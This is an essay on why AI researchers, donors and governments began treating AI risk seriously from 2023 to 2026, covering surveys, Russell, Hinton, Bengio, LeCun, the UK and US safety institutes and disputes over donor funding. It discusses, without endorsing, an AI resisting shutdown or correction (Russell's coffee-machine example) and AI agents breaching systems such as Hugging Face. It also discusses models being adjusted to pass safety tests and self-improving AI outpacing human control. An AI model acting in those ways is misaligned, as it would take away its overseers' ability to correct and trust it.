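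Worried researchers may also have been more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that few people left once they saw the questions. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought only a little or hardly at all about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment. It is therefore very unlikely that committed safety supporters produced the overall median. This evidence is less help in judging the 70 per cent who wanted more priority for safety, because Grace does not report the same check for that question.

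Other surveys show how stronger selection can affect results. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom included people who had attended conferences they organised and so knew who was asking. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median extinction risk of about 50 per cent among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that AI researchers may be unusually optimistic about their own field, which could bias results in the other direction.

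AI Impacts is not independent of safety donors. Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys, including $50 for each respondent, and Grace and her colleagues thank Tallinn and several Open Philanthropy staff for their help. Grace says funding for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. But the funding may have been easy to find because safety donors like this kind of survey.

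Those donors, however, are more likely to have influenced which questions AI Impacts asked than which answers it got, since somebody inventing results to please them would have chosen different ones. Respondents were most concerned about AI spreading false information, which 86 per cent called a substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion, dangerous groups making weapons, authoritarian control and inequality came next, ahead of AI systems with the wrong goals. AI Impacts also published the fall in expected extreme outcomes in 2023.

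### Stuart Russell and the wrong objective

In their 1995 textbook, Russell and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if AI researchers achieved their aim. Russell says he began giving talks in 2013 about how badly the arrival of superhuman AI could go.

In 2014 Russell published a short version of his argument, which AI Impacts later showed to its respondents. He argued that the objective designers give an AI system covers only some of the things people care about. A system that pursues this objective very effectively may push everything else to an extreme, because nothing in the objective counts against doing so. For example, a delivery system told only to save time would have no reason to protect pedestrians. Russell compared this to stories like that of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and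 then could not eat.

This reason is an argument that does not depend on when superhuman AI arrives. Money also explains his views poorly, since he spoke out before Open Philanthropy funded his centre. AI progress may still have affected when he began campaigning. He had asked the question in 1995 but did not campaign on it until after deep learning began producing striking results.

In the 2023 survey, 54 per cent of researchers called the problem Russell described very important or among the most important in AI, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems. Both ratings were higher than in 2016. But respondents did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems. A researcher could accept Russell's argument and still carry on with ordinary AI research, as Yoshua Bengio did for several years.

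### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

In 2015, Hinton already thought AI might have terrible consequences. The New Yorker's article on Bostrom from that year describes a conversation between the two at a meeting in London. Hinton did not expect the kind of AI that Bostrom feared before 2070, and he thought governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

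In May 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. In interviews he attributed his change of mind partly to what language models could do. Google's PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he had regarded as a sign of real understanding, and GPT-4 seemed to know far more than any person despite having far fewer connections than a human brain. He also pointed to how computers learn. Thousands of copies of a model can study different material and share what they learn almost at once, whereas people have to teach each other slowly through language. Hinton had spent decades trying to make computers learn more like the brain, and he now suspected that the computers' way of learning was better. He had expected AI to overtake people in 30 to 50 years, but now estimated 5 to 20.

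Computers could share what they had learned long before 2023, so the new evidence was mainly how well the models performed. Hinton is therefore a strong case for the capability explanation. Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for about ten years. His warning is more striking because a leading developer had paid him to help build the technology he was warning about.

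Bengio gave a similar reason but put more weight on the argument in Russell's book. He had already accepted that argument, so ChatGPT mainly changed how urgent he thought the problem was.

Hinton and Bengio both shortened their forecasts in 2023, as the average survey respondent did, but unlike that respondent they also became much more worried. This may be because they had already accepted that AI that surpassed people would be dangerous, so a shorter forecast was enough to make them act. Researchers who expected advanced AI to be useful and controllable could shorten their forecasts and simply expect the benefits sooner.

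### Yann LeCun and the researchers who were not persuaded

LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio about what language models show. He argues that a system trained mainly to predict text does not understand the physical world, cannot plan properly and has less common sense than a cat. He thinks human-level intelligence will require a different kind of AI, so he saw ChatGPT's fluency as little evidence of when dangerous systems would arrive. AI agents that now complete long software tasks have weakened his claim about planning, but those tasks barely test whether the agents understand the physical world.

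LeCun also has an objection that does not depend on language models. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. They said humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals competing for status, and engineers have no need to build it into machines. Russell replied online that even without such a desire, a machine whose only goal was to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not fetch the coffee afterwards. LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that designers could correct mistakes as they found them.

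LeCun and Russell therefore disagree mainly about whether designers would have a chance to correct their mistakes. LeCun compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made reliable through years of improvement. That comparison works if early failures are small and visible. Russell worries that a sufficiently capable system could resist correction, or do great damage the first time it failed. A more impressive chatbot does not settle this disagreement, which helps explain why the models that alarmed Hinton did not alarm LeCun.

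LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, and Alexander notes that he now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Both roles could make him less willing to accept that AI is dangerous. But he gave the same reasons in 2019, before he had his own company, and Hinton changed his mind while working for Google.

Many less famous researchers were also sceptical. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55 per cent of respondents said that concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. The figure had been 59 per cent in 2022, so ChatGPT did little to change it. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 64 per cent of whom rejected the idea that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century.

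### Staff at AI companies in 2026

By July 2026 many AI developers were citing the speed of AI progress as a reason for concern. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, who had worked in AI for ten years, wrote that its progress kept surprising her however often she updated her predictions. Another, the computer scientist Dawn Song, pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software.

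Their concern also draws on an old idea. The statement warns that AI which automates AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control it. Tallinn had read the same basic argument in Yudkowsky's blog posts almost 20 years earlier. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They describe the argument as the reason many of the field's leaders expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technology. In 2023, the typical respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave the argument for this kind of feedback loop about even odds of being broadly correct. Recent progress may have made people take this older argument more seriously.

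Researchers' attitudes to slowing AI down may also have changed since 2023. That year, 35 per cent of respondents to AI Impacts' survey said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39 per cent said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between their results does not measure how many people changed their minds.

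### How far to trust stated reasons

People are better at reporting what they believe than at knowing why they came to believe it. A famous product such as ChatGPT is easy to remember and sounds like a respectable reason for a scientist to change position, while the gradual influence of friends, students and newspaper articles is harder to notice. Bengio says he and Hinton reached their conclusions without talking, but the two had known each other for decades, were following the same news and knew many of the same people.

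Earlier records make some accounts more believable. In the 2015 conversation, Hinton gave a date of 2070, long before he had a change of mind to explain, which supports his claim that his forecast changed. The conversation also shows that his fears predate ChatGPT. Russell's early textbook supports his claim that he thought about the problem before safety donors took an interest in him. Bengio's account of reading Russell's draft without acting on it depends more on memory, but he is less likely to have made it up because it is unflattering.

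All three also had something to lose by speaking out. Bengio has said he avoided the subject partly because he wanted to feel good about his work, and researchers who still want to feel that way have a motive to dismiss the danger. The warnings brought Hinton and Bengio a large new audience, but both were already among the most honoured scientists in their field and needed attention less than most people do.

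A researcher's public statement also reflects both reasons for believing something and reasons for saying it publicly. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder whose team probably built ChatGPT, signed the 2026 statement partly to help establish "common knowledge" that AI companies might need to coordinate. He may have held that opinion for years and waited until enough colleagues would sign with him. The date a researcher speaks out is therefore only a rough guide to when or why they became worried.

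## Why governments began to pay, 2023–2026

Before 2023, AI safety groups outside AI companies depended mainly on private donors. In April 2023 Britain promised £100 million for an AI taskforce, and other governments followed, mostly with smaller sums.

The table shows some of the main commitments. The British figures come from government announcements, including HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and from Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The American figures for 2026 come from Almeida's *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (2026).

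| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | US National Science Foundation programme | $20 million, partly from Open Philanthropy | Safety research |
| April 2023 | UK taskforce, later the AI Safety Institute | £100 million | At first AI infrastructure and public services, then safety testing |
| April 2024 | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Safety research and testing |
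| June 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | £240 million | Safety research and testing |
| Fiscal year 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million | Testing and standards |
| Fiscal year 2026 | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | $45 million | AI research, some of it on safety |
| October 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | £120 million more | Testing, research and technical standards |
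| October 2026 | UK biosecurity and cyber-defence projects | £295 million | Security |

Little of the money in the table pays for regulation. Britain's institute tests AI models and does research, but it has no power to make a company change a model or delay its release. The European AI Office, which opened in 2024, is mainly a regulator. It supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, so its budget is a poor measure of how much Europe spends on safety research.

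The number of institutes also makes the new spending look larger than it was. In November 2024 Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, counted ten institutes in an international network. Japan had set up its institute that February inside an existing technology agency. Singapore gave the job to a university research centre that it had begun funding in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. China's counterpart, launched in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions. The US announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, but its budget was about a tenth of Britain's, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025).

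The National Science Foundation's programme is the clearest case of a donor drawing public money into the field. The agency invited applications three months after ChatGPT appeared, but this followed about a year of negotiation, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted the programme. The programme was small compared with what Britain was about to spend.

### Britain's decision, month by month

British politicians had heard warnings about advanced AI for years. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how a House of Lords committee discussed superintelligent machines in 2018 and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane". The government's 2021 AI strategy proposed some work on catastrophic risks in a section at the end. The three wrote their history at GovAI, which Open Philanthropy has funded, but the dates and documents they rely on are mostly public.

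The taskforce came before the famous warnings of 2023. Ministers announced it on 13 March, in a review of foreign and defence policy. OpenAI released GPT-4 the next day. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the British technology investor Ian Hogarth signed it. A week later ministers published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators. They thought it was too early for specific rules on large language models.

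The £100 million followed on 24 April. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* presented it mostly as a way to help the economy grow. Ministers wanted "sovereign" capabilities, so that Britain would not have to rely on AI from abroad, and planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public services. Safety was also an aim. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called it the greatest capability Britain could develop, because businesses and the public would not adopt AI they didn't trust.

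The government's priorities changed in May. On the 24th, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from AI's economic opportunities to its risks. He also got all three executives to promise the government early access to new models.

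In the same account, Sunak asks why the three had signed a statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the Center for AI Safety did not publish it until 30 May. Sunak may have heard about it in advance, or TIME's informants may have combined two conversations. By then Sunak was already looking for ways to tighten the rules, as RNA News' *Rishi Sunak races to tighten rules for AI* reports, and people in the industry were calling the two-month-old white paper out of date.

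In early June Sunak announced a summit on AI safety. Policymakers were "in a state of panic" at the time, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). Matt Clifford, a technology investor advising Sunak on the taskforce, said on television that people could already use AI to design biological weapons or launch large cyber-attacks, a warning reported in The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). Later that month the government made Hogarth chair of the taskforce and gave it a new focus on safety. Hogarth had signed the pause letter and written that people were "not powerless to slow down this race".

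By October British officials were asking other countries to agree that AI could cause "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*). At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, China and the US both signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI, and governments commissioned a scientific report chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Leading companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release, though *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) found few details of how this would work. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

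Britain therefore committed the £100 million before its leaders publicly expressed alarm about extinction. ChatGPT and the hope of economic growth seem to have prompted the funding, and the events of May and June changed what it paid for.

### Alarm and the groups that spread it

Alarm at new AI systems best explains how quickly the government changed direction. The main arguments about AI risk were the same in May as in 2018, when the House of Lords committee set them aside, but the technology had changed a great deal.

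Clifford gave this reason to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a week after the summit (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He said that AI systems had surprised their developers. He expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much to build as GPT-4, and said nobody could tell in advance what those models would be able to do.

Clifford also argued that a government should do some of the testing because companies do not know enough about the most serious biological and cyber threats, since much of that knowledge is secret. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, but it had no major competitor at the time. He thought commercial pressure would make such a long delay much harder next time. He was defending a policy he had helped to carry out, but his argument doesn't depend on believing that AI will cause human extinction.

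Politicians learned about the dangers of AI partly through donor-funded groups, such as the two behind the pause letter and the extinction statement. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited the pause letter in Parliament when he argued that companies should have to show their systems were safe. The two groups influenced when the warnings reached ministers and how much attention those warnings got.

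However, donor money does not explain why Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, and their names made it hard to ignore. Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, also pressed ministers to act. In *A New National Purpose*, they urged the government to spend more, and faster, on making Britain a leader in safe AI. Their joint support gave a government of either party political cover for such a policy.

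### Companies and national rivalry

The company heads encouraged the summit, but it is unclear whether the idea was theirs. Ritchie and colleagues write that the three men told Sunak in May that Britain could lead one. In TIME's account, Britain was already planning the summit and Sunak invited them. The House of Lords committee had proposed an international summit on AI in 2018. Hassabis also briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI threatened humanity's existence, according to the New Statesman (2026).

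The companies had a clearer effect on what the institute could do. British officials asked for the weights of their models, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to copy it. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments might then ask for them too. The officials soon found that they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat window, so they dropped the request. They had also decided that staying on good terms with the companies was more important than winning the argument, because the institute had no legal right to see the models.

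The companies and the testers did reach a compromise on secrecy. Some researchers feared that a company able to watch the tests could adjust its model to pass them, so the companies agreed not to keep records of what the testers did. In return, the testers kept classified information out of the models. For example, they might ask for help with a harmless virus, because a model that could give expert advice on it could probably do the same for a dangerous one.

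National ambition helps explain why Britain moved first and spent so much. Sunak said he wanted the country to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". James Heale of *The Spectator* reported that some of his staff thought technology could bring him political wins. Britain could not match the US or China in building AI models, but £100 million was enough to make it a leader in testing them.

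The US did not want to leave that role to Britain. US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo announced an American institute at Bletchley, days after Sunak had promised the world's first. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) describes the Americans as unwilling to give up much leadership even to a close ally. Several later institutes followed the British example, so the ten institutes are not all independent signs that governments had become worried.

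### Did donors take over the agenda?

Critics said that a few private donors' worries had become public policy. *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (Byline Times, 2023), an investigation by the journalistic non-profit The Citizens, found that David Krueger, one of the taskforce's two listed expert researchers, had received about $2.3 million from organisations linked to effective altruism. Paul Christiano, also part of the taskforce, had advised Open Philanthropy when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then his employer. Clifford's ties were to industry, since DeepMind's co-founders had invested in his company, Entrepreneur First.

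Others objected to what the government was neglecting. Before the summit, the Institute for Government (2023) noted complaints about a narrow guest list and too much attention to hypothetical future risks. The Record contrasted the new taskforce with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government had founded in 2018. Ministers had since lost interest in letting the centre scrutinise the public sector's own use of algorithms. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that talk of existential risk often distracted from the harm companies were already doing.

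The US had a similar dispute. In March 2024 The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described a reported staff revolt over Christiano's expected appointment at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the new American institute. He became the new institute's head of AI safety that April.

British officials answered some of these criticisms. The taskforce said all its appointments would follow the department's usual rules on conflicts of interest, but the department did not reply when The Citizens asked what this meant in practice. Clifford told MPs that AI was "not a doom and gloom story". He said the summit had included sessions on bias and discrimination, and he rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, told TIME that a body that represents the public should make decisions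 about the technology.

The Citizens showed that people with ties to donors and companies had places on the taskforce, but not that ministers would have chosen differently without them. In 2023 many of the people who knew how to test AI for catastrophic risks had either worked at an AI company or received money from a safety donor, so a government that wanted such experts within months would have had trouble avoiding both groups. This is good evidence for an indirect version of the money explanation, in which donors paid for the expertise years before governments wanted it.

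Two later appointments added to the suspicion about companies. Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic, and Clifford joined the company in 2026, as AInauten noted. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records only one meeting between Sunak and Anthropic while he was in office, apart from any encounters at large events. The officials who reviewed his appointment found no suggestion that he had made decisions in the hope of a job. Because both appointments came years later, they are weak evidence of what either man wanted in 2023.

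### New governments and new names

Sunak lost the July 2024 election, and Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Both changes tested how far government support depended on the politicians who had started it.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) reported that Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, sounded very much like Vance. Kyle said in the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". But ministers also said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to study crime. Fifteen months earlier, Clifford had told MPs that he considered bias a safety risk.

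In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre kept working on cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and also had to assess AI systems from rival countries. Congress gave it $10 million for 2026 and rejected large cuts the administration had proposed for its parent agency.

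National security and economic competition therefore lasted better than the other motives. Ministers stopped presenting bias as part of the institute's job, and they said much less about extinction. Even Hassabis, who had discussed existential threats with Sunak, presented AI to Labour's cabinet as a solution to the government's problems. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models, but a year after the election it had not introduced them. One possible reason, according to Ritchie and colleagues, is that ministers feared losing American investment.

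The institute itself kept government support after Sunak left office. Labour gave it £240 million in June 2025, as part of £2 billion for a national AI plan. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he abolished the department it belonged to, but Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that the institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. This suggests that its survival did not depend only on donors' allies having persuaded Sunak.

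Ministers also valued the institute's early access to new AI models. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, write that it was the only body outside the US with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. They argue that this expertise gives Britain something to offer the countries that build the most powerful AI. Cavanaugh was a fellow at GovAI when he wrote this, but ministers made similar claims. In June 2026, one told the House of Lords that the institute had used its early access to identify risks before release (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

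AI progress also continued to matter. The UK pledged the extra £120 million in October 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic models had been involved in security incidents during testing. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* says these incidents increased the pressure on governments. Security and alarm are therefore hard to separate as motives, because AI became a greater security problem as it improved.

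In the same package, the government set aside £165 million to protect against biological threats, £60 million for cyber-defence and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in important computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic offered the new biosecurity laboratory free use of their models, worth up to £200 million. Britain was also investing £1.6 billion in its own AI companies and hardware. The AI Security Institute says its grants for outside research total a little over £15 million, so very little of the new public money reached the independent researchers whom private donors had been supporting.

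## The charge of a billionaire-funded network and the replies, 2023–2026

Critics have long traced the influence of AI safety to a few rich donors. In 2023 they mostly complained about who paid the people advising governments. By September 2026 President Trump was calling fears of AI taking over the world a hoax, and commentators on the right were blaming those fears on effective altruist money.

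The critics say that a few donors pay for most of the field, that the money bought influence over lawmakers and created public alarm, and that AI companies exaggerate the danger for profit. Grant records can show who paid, but not why people believe AI is dangerous or whether they are right.

### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay people who work temporarily in government. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal,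 who wanted to require companies to get a licence for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy had also provided almost all the funding for CSET, the Georgetown think tank, giving it $97 million. In spring 2023 Open Philanthropy gave more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, for work on AI and biosecurity. That April a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, circulated a plan for AI licensing that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the plan was not yet final and that RAND's rules prevented funders from influencing its conclusions.

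The donors also had ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on its board, and Holden Karnofsky was married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz said any profit from his investment would go to philanthropy, and a spokesperson said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still thought it was a conflict of interest for fellows to work on issues where their funder had policy goals.

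Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the programme did not pursue particular policies, place fellows in particular offices or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks. But Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. It added that candidates need not share any particular worldview, so the document doesn't show that Horizon turned people away for disagreeing.

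Politico showed that donors had paid for people close to the lawmaking, but not that those people changed any laws. The senators' offices that replied said the senators made their own decisions or that staff supervised the fellows. Senators who already cared about AI were probably more likely to want a fellow. A better test would compare what each office did before and after its fellow arrived, and include offices that wanted a fellow but did not get one.

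Both supporters and critics told Politico that the network had grown because Congress had so few staff who understood technology. Open Philanthropy's money may have mattered a great deal if the alternative was no technical adviser, but less if another programme would have sent someone similar. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science were already paying for congressional technology fellows.

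### The fear of entrenching big companies

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who attended a Senate forum on AI in 2023, objected from the left. She worried that attention to extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also thought that licensing would strengthen existing monopolies, because only a few companies could meet its requirements. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over many customers, but a start-up may not have any customers yet.

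Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might pay attention to AI only once. If so, any time it spent on distant dangers would leave less for present ones.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, argued that rules for the most powerful models would give smaller companies an advantage, since only companies with vast resources build such models. He and Raji could both be right, because a rule that covers only very expensive models doesn't apply to a small company until it tries to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic. The cost of complying could then help to keep it out.

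The companies disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to adopt it, but the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". This counts against a plan shared by the companies, but Altman could still have seen an advantage for his own company.

The argument returned in September 2026. In *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) accused AI firms of using unproven warnings to justify restricting smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation.

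Some evidence suggests that concern about extinction has not pushed out other concerns. AI ethics kept a steady share of papers at leading conferences while safety's share rose. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children. But courts and universities have more time for separate problems than Congress does, so Venkatasubramanian's worry about lawmakers could still be correct.

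### How much money?

Most claims about the network's size go back to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and culture who has catalogued hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI. Her 2023 total for effective altruist spending in this area was half a billion dollars, and she gave a figure of $883 million in another summary.

Weiss-Blatt later said that the public data behind both totals had left out the Future of Life Institute's $665 million in cryptocurrency. In a post on X, copied in the online collection *Test Information Space*, she raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The revised totals mix a gift the institute could spend only gradually with grants donors had already paid out.

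By October 2026 her total had reached $2.879 billion. Coefficient Giving accounted for about $2.034 billion of this, including more than $1 billion it was projected to give in 2026. Without the projection, the total falls below $1.9 billion. Coefficient Giving may well give that much in 2026, but money given then cannot explain why people founded safety organisations in 2021 or why Britain set up a taskforce in 2023.

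Some of the remaining $845 million consists of transfers between related bodies, such as Open Philanthropy's support for the Long-Term Future Fund. If a donor gives $10 million to a fund and the fund passes it all to a research group, adding both payments produces $20 million, although the group has only $10 million to spend.

The total also includes money from Macroscopic Ventures, which gave about $30 million in 2025, according to its profile on the Effective Altruism Forum. It has also funded work on the welfare of AI systems, which many people would not count as AI safety. It was an early investor in Anthropic, so, like Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, it has a financial interest in a leading AI company.

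The count probably also misses some money, because public records omit private gifts and what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers. The exact total matters less than how concentrated the money is. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70 per cent of Weiss-Blatt's figure, and a more careful count would probably still find that one donor supplied most of the philanthropic funding. Open Philanthropy's staff have said they hope other donors of that size will appear, so they do not dispute that the field depends heavily on one donor.

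In 2026 the Bull Moose Project published a rival estimate, claiming that a network centred on Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post, calls the New York Post's article on these figures deceptive. Figures this large may include spending on other causes, since Open Philanthropy has given far more to global health than to AI. The Post also reported $611 million in gifts to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations, and said that 99.8 per cent of the candidates were Democrats. Because it combined these gifts, readers could not tell how much went to politicians and how much to research.

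### Did donors create public distrust?

In November 2025, David Sacks used Weiss-Blatt's work to argue that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had turned Americans against AI. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

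That conclusion follows only if the two countries are alike in other ways that affect opinion, but they differ in press freedom, recent economic growth and much else. A more useful study would compare American cities or states that saw many donor-funded campaigns with similar ones that saw few, using polls taken before and after the campaigns.

Open Philanthropy answered that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, objected more directly, telling Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If donors had created public distrust, people would probably have worried more about the dangers the donors described.

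Opposition to data centres supports Adelstein's point, because people can object to higher electricity bills without having heard of superhuman AI. In a 2026 poll cited by Lichtenberg, 64 per cent of Americans thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity prices. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of the year. Donors may still have affected which dangers came to mind for people who already disliked the industry.

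Weiss-Blatt describes the groups she has mapped as a top-down movement rather than a grassroots one, while Adelstein calls them fragmented. Both descriptions may be right, because one donor can fund hundreds of groups without telling them what to conclude.

Muehlhauser has defended Open Philanthropy's grants by saying that its AI teams spend almost no time promoting particular policies, and that its grantees often argue for different and sometimes nearly opposite ones. Open Philanthropy has also funded hundreds of people who disagree with its basic assumptions, including some who doubt that AI poses catastrophic risks.

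This is a good answer to the claim that grantees take orders. It is a weaker answer to the claim that Open Philanthropy shapes the debate, because choosing who can afford to work on a subject full-time is a form of influence. One critic inside the movement has guessed, without giving an example, that publicly criticising Moskovitz makes it harder to get his money.

Muehlhauser also acknowledges that most people in AI policy are personally left of centre, and that Good Ventures does not see itself as the right funder for some conservative policy work. His team has recommended such projects to other donors but says it has found too few good ones. This political imbalance gives some support to complaints about the field's politics, but it would not explain why a liberal donor should prefer warnings about extinction to warnings about bias.

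### Evaluators and reporters

Conflicts of interest are a concern even for people who think AI is dangerous. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* examines SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices. Its main funder is Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and is an observer on its board. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI on projects that include its rating methods.

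SaferAI has published three downgrades, which suggests that its ratings are not simply favours to friends. The article criticises SaferAI for publishing no policy on conflicts of interest. Drug regulators would expect to know if an early investor in a drug company was paying the people who judged its products, even if their judgements were harsh. Someone could want the same rule for AI without thinking SaferAI's ratings are wrong.

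The Fox News reporter Leo Briceno applied this complaint to journalism. *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* (Briceno, 2026) criticised TIME, The Verge and others for not telling readers that a non-profit backed by an Anthropic investor was funding some of their AI reporters. Disclosure would let readers look for bias, but to find it they would have to compare these reporters' articles with those of colleagues at the same publications.

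Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes a weaker argument, likening AI safety experts to what it calls the "censorship industry". It notes that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, works with RAND, and that more than half of RAND's funding comes from the US government. It also criticises METR's chief executive for supporting open borders. None of this is evidence about whether METR's tests are accurate, which other researchers could check by repeating them.

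Some of the donors' money goes to people who investigate AI companies. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That investigation is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety groups exist to protect the whole industry. It fits more easily with favouritism towards Anthropic, so similar investigations of Anthropic would be a better sign of independence.

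### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI has also suspected that Elon Musk was behind its critics. In 2025, during its legal fight with him, it subpoenaed several small non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode, which campaigns for AI laws, and The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Both groups said Musk did not fund them.

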